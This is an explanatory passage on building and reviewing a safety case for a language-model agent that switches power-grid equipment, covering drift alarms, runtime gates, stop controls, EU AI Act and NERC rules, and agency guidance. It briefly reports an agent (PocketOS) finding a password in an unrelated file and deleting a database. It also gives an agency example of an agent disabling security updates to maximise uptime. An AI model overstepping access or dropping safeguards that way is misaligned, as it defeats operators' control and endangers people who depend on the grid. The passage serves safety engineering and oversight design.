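An agent's record can also go out of date even if nobody has changed the agent, because its accuracy can fall as it receives data unlike its training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this model drift. On a grid, the cause might be a new data centre that moves the evening peak, or a few thousand new rooftop solar panels.

Unsafe proposals are too rare to reveal drift in time. If the agent makes 350 proposals a week and the share that are unsafe triples from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, unsafe proposals go from one every 29 weeks to one every 10 weeks on average, and nobody would notice the change for months.

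Refusals by the gate are more frequent. Suppose the gate refused 1% of proposals during the trial, or three or four a week. If refusals are independent, ten or more in one week would happen by chance only about once in six years, so ten is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If the refusal rate triples, the alarm has a 60% chance of going off in any given week and an 84% chance within two. Real refusals cluster during storms and heatwaves, so false alarms will be more frequent than once in six years. A sudden absence of refusals is also worth investigating, because the gate may have stopped working.

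Engineers can chart the two earlier operating-domain checks in the same way. The first is the gap between predicted and metered flows. The second is the share of decisions that fall far from any tested condition, which can rise before the agent makes any mistakes.

These comparisons should use the original trial's figures as the baseline. If the refusal rate grows by 10% a month and engineers compare each month only with the one before, no single increase looks alarming, even though the rate triples in a year.

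When a measure passes its threshold, the agent goes back a stage or hands over to conventional control, which CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend. Operators can take over only if they still know how to do the job, so a utility with an autonomous agent should probably run without it one day a month, including some busy days.

### What going back cannot undo

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had already crashed stayed down. The number of computers online didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29, ten days after the release. Restoring an agent's old version is limited in the same way, because it changes what the agent will do next but doesn't reconnect a city that the agent has already cut off or reverse a cascading failure.

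Some harm also builds up too slowly for short stages to catch. A transformer that runs too hot ages faster, and cooling it doesn't restore the lost years of life. Suppose an agent overheats transformers in a way that takes ten days to show up in an inspection. If the utility doubles the number of substations every day, starting from one, the agent is running all 20 by the sixth day. If the utility waits 60 days at each step, only one substation has the problem when the inspectors find it. Each stage therefore has to last long enough to reveal the slowest harm it is supposed to catch.

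Moving an agent back to an earlier stage doesn't undo what it has already done, so being able to do this is no reason to grant authority over irreversible actions sooner. The utility can leave such actions out of the agent's permissions, or have an operator approve each one however good the agent's record is. Operator approval is probably enough for disconnecting customers. Closing a line with an open work permit should be left out of the agent's permissions, because no record of safe closings justifies the risk of closing a line while a crew is still working on it.

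## Assembling and judging the safety case

After a staged rollout, a utility has a hazard list, simulator results, proofs, shadow-mode logs and drill records, produced by different people for different purposes. Somebody has to decide whether together they justify giving the agent more authority. A safety case arranges this evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, so that an operator, insurer or regulator can accept the argument or identify the step that fails. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

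### A safety case for the switching agent

Suppose a utility wants its language model agent to switch equipment at one substation without an operator approving each action. One of the three 160 MW lines to the city ends there, and the agent takes about 900 actions a year. The top claim is:

*Within its operating domain, the agent will break a safety limit at this substation no more than once in 50 years.*

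Fifty years amounts to 45,000 actions, so the failure rate must be no higher than 1 in 45,000. The operating domain is the one from the earlier example, with transfers of up to 300 MW, at most one line out of service and no storm warning. The domain also includes only one version of the model, its instructions and its tools.

Five sub-claims support the top claim. The evidence is invented but uses the sample sizes from earlier examples.

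| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety limits cover the harms that matter | Two teams found 46 hazardous situations, and their overlap suggests about four more | The teams overlook different things | Their training is similar, so they may share blind spots |
| The agent makes fewer than 1 unsafe proposal in 1,000 | 3,000 shadow proposals, none unsafe | This substation resembles the other 19 | Only about 150 of the proposals concerned this substation |
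| The runtime gate misses fewer than 1 unsafe proposal in 100 | It blocked all 299 unsafe proposals in a test | The network model matches the real grid | Every test used correct breaker records |
| The agent can't act except through the gate | An access review, and failed attempts on a test rig | No other working password is within its reach | The PocketOS agent found one in an unrelated file |
| An operator can take over safely | 20 successful drills | Somebody is free to respond | No drill took place on a busy night |

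If the agent and the gate fail independently, the second and third sub-claims give a failure rate of

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

or one broken limit every 110 years. This seems comfortably inside the target. Each of the two figures has 95% confidence, however, so the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%. The other three sub-claims have no place in the multiplication, but the result depends on them. If the agent has a second route to the breakers, for example, the gate's miss rate is irrelevant.

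### Reading it as a reviewer

A reviewer should look hard at the assumptions, because a false one can undo a claim whose evidence is sound. In this case the weak point is the data. The gate reads the same breaker records as the agent, and nobody tested it with wrong ones. If wrong records cause 1 unsafe proposal in 10, as in the earlier three-layer example, the gate misses 10.9% of unsafe proposals. The failure rate becomes

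1/1,000 × 0.109 ≈ 1 in 9,200

or one broken limit every ten years, and the top claim fails.

Adding the separate breaker measurement from that example makes the argument hold. The gate then misses about 2% of unsafe proposals, and the failure rate falls to 1 in 50,000, or one broken limit every 55 years, which only just meets the target.

Other shared causes are easier to spot if the utility lists the data, software, supplier, power source and staff that each safeguard depends on. Any entry that appears under more than one safeguard needs an explanation. For example, the gate and the alarm for broken limits may run on the same server. If the server fails, the gate blocks every action, which is safe, but the alarm stops working while the agent's last action is still taking effect.

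The reviewer must also find out what has changed since the tests. A quick check is to compare the version numbers in the shadow log with those on the control-room computer. Suppose the supplier has since updated the model. The 3,000 clean proposals came from the old version, so a cautious reviewer might assume that the new one makes 1 unsafe proposal in 100. Even with the repaired gate, that rate would mean a broken limit every five and a half years. Replaying the recorded decisions through the new version takes about two days, so this test should rarely be skipped.

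Evidence from other substations deserves similar suspicion. The 150 proposals from this substation are too few to support the sub-claim by themselves. Counting all 3,000 is reasonable if the substations have similar equipment and layouts, but the safety case must include evidence that they do.

The case should name somebody on every shift who can stop the agent, and include records of that person stopping it. Stopping the agent should cut its access at the switching interface and cancel any approved commands that the gate has not yet sent. The operator then needs to know which steps the agent had finished. A stop control limits how many more actions follow, but the case should not credit it with preventing a single fast action, since PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Twenty successful drills, like the delivery drone's 20 flights, are too few to show that a handover will work.

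A safety case sometimes includes the agent's own explanations of its decisions. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that merely rationalise an outcome from those that provide testable evidence. An explanation such as "I opened the line because the transfer was 150 MW" is useful if a reviewer can check the meter reading and show that the agent refuses to open the line at 200 MW. Otherwise, it should not count as evidence.

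A satisfied reviewer can still attach conditions, such as an expiry date and a list of changes that suspend the approval. Reviewers may also reach different verdicts on the same case. A utility might accept one broken limit in 50 years at its own substation. An insurer that covers 30 utilities using the same agent has to consider that one faulty update could produce 30 claims on the same day, and this case contains no evidence about that risk.

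### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. Leveson, co-author of the STPA guide, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She proposes that analysts look for ways the system could be unsafe, as STPA does.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Those preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. Three thousand clean proposals could similarly reassure a utility's staff, who might stop asking whether the graders would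 have noticed a loss of N-1 security.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside consultants. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed an approach called Assurance 2.0, want to put the doubts into the argument itself. They call a reason why a claim might be false a "defeater", and they record each one along with the evidence that answers it. One defeater for the gate is that it might read the same wrong record as the agent, and only a test with wrong records can answer it.

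This helps, but authors may still list only the doubts they can answer, so somebody else has to attack the case, preferably somebody who gains nothing from the agent's approval. Defenders of safety cases reply that other methods have the same weakness, since an inspector with a checklist can tick the boxes they expect to tick. That is fair, but there is little evidence from any industry on whether safety cases reduce accidents compared with the alternatives.

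The criticism seems right about how safety cases go wrong, but it supports independent review more strongly than it supports giving up the written argument. A utility can test its reviewers by planting errors in a copy of the case, such as a wrong version number or a missing assumption. Suppose the reviewers find six of ten planted errors, along with nine genuine ones. If the planted errors were about as hard to find as the genuine ones, there were probably 9 / 0.6 = 15 genuine errors, six of which remain undiscovered.

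### What the law requires

The EU AI Act is binding, and it treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition and delayed the high-risk rules for these systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

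Under the new definition, a safety component either is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. Software used only for automation or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A wrong command from the switching agent could energise a line while a crew is working on it, or cut power to a hospital, so the agent may qualify even though its purpose, getting maintenance done, sounds like automation. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough to make a system high-risk, whatever its stated purpose. A utility that lets an agent switch lines by itself should therefore probably plan for high-risk status.

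The European Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, add the condition that the company using the system must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same agent could then be classed as high-risk at one utility but not at its smaller neighbour, even if both share the line it switches.

Agents that only advise are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes demand forecasts and a tool that warns the control room of impending outages. One reason for excluding the warning tool is that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks the risk that operators come to rely on the tool and it misses a real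 outage. An agent that reviews outage requests, like those in California, falls between these examples. The guidelines won't settle how to classify it because, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge, they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

For a high-risk system, the Act requires much of what goes into a safety case, including risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight with a way to stop the system. Tests must use measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defines in advance. But providers of grid agents generally assess their own compliance. Among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, are currently subject to outside assessment. Self-assessment is open to the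 same confirmation bias that critics see in safety cases.

American utilities must follow NERC's reliability standards. According to the industry site Energy Central, almost all of NERC's cybersecurity standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. Other standards apply whether a person or an AI agent operates the switches. For example, NERC's TOP-001 requires transmission operators to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, including how losing a component would affect it. An agent that acts just after one assessment could leave the grid insecure for almost half an hour before the next, which is another reason to include the N-1 test in the gate. NERC has also published a non-binding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations.

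### What the authorities advise

The December 2025 joint principles from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners advise infrastructure operators that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. This advice is a problem for the worked case. Although the utility could argue that the gate makes the safety decision and the language model only proposes actions, the calculation relies on the model making fewer than 1 unsafe proposal in 1,000. Without that figure, the reviewer has to assume that every proposal might be unsafe, and a gate that misses 2% of them would let through 18 unsafe actions a year.

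To meet the target without relying on the model, the gate could miss at most 1 unsafe proposal in 45,000. Showing this takes about 135,000 tests without a miss. A simulator could run them in under four hours at a tenth of a second each. But the tests would need a realistic mix of wrong records, and the gate would have to catch nearly all of those records. Few utilities could claim this today. A utility that follows the principles strictly should therefore keep its language model agent in an advisory role or have an operator approve each action.

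The same agencies place large language models mainly in business systems and smaller predictive models closer to the equipment. They also note that current AI standards mostly cover ordinary computer systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of operational technology.

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance specifically on AI agents, issued by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Switching a transmission line would not fit that description, though drafting the paperwork for it might. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped before giving it to an agent.

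Most of the guidance concerns cybersecurity, but several points apply equally to accidents. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should have no write access to the logs of their actions. The agencies recommend STPA for analysing the whole system and a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents. They give the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart.

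The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly cover real conditions, which can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. A reviewer could reasonably cite this warning against any safety case that relies mainly on benchmark scores.

The American standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated April 7, announced that NIST is developing a profile to apply its voluntary AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to cover rigorous testing, predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation, and to help operators state their requirements to suppliers. One example in the note is a plant-monitoring system that watches for conditions outside its "verified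 regions of validity", a concept close to the operating domain in the worked case. The note contains no test or target that a utility could apply.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals most directly with AI in safety functions. It sorts AI by how it is used, from performing a safety function to having no effect on one, and by whether existing safety methods are adequate for the technology. A gate that runs a conventional power-flow solver needs no AI, so engineers can develop it under ordinary safety standards. A large language model would probably fall in the most difficult class, for which nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. A technical report can only inform, while a technical specification, such as the report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, can set requirements. A utility has to meet them only if a law, regulator or contract requires it.

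### Which texts give a number

| Text | Status | Measurable threshold | Left to the operator or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems | Keep logs for at least six months; report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days | The acceptable failure rate |
| NERC's TOP-001 | Binding | Assess the grid at least every 30 minutes | Whether and how to use AI |
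| Principles from CISA and ASD's ACSC | Advice | None for safety | When to revert from AI to conventional control |
| Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Advice | None | Which tasks are low-risk, and when to extend autonomy |
| Concept note by Sheh and Stanley | Plan for voluntary guidance | None | Everything, for now |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information | None of its own | The target, for which IEC 61508 offers its integrity levels |

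Even the numbers in the Act are open to interpretation. A blackout that operators reverse in an afternoon may not count as "irreversible", so the two-day deadline may not apply. The December 2025 principles include some figures in a fictional plan to use AI for generator maintenance. The plan aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to keep data traffic below 80% of the network's capacity, but it only requires false alarms to be "rare".

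None of these texts specifies whether one broken limit in 50 years is acceptable, so the utility has to propose that figure and defend it to its regulator. The Act's requirement to set thresholds before testing is useful even for utilities outside Europe. A utility that wrote down 1 in 45,000 before the trial can't quietly change its target to 1 in 9,000 after a reviewer finds the shared breaker records.
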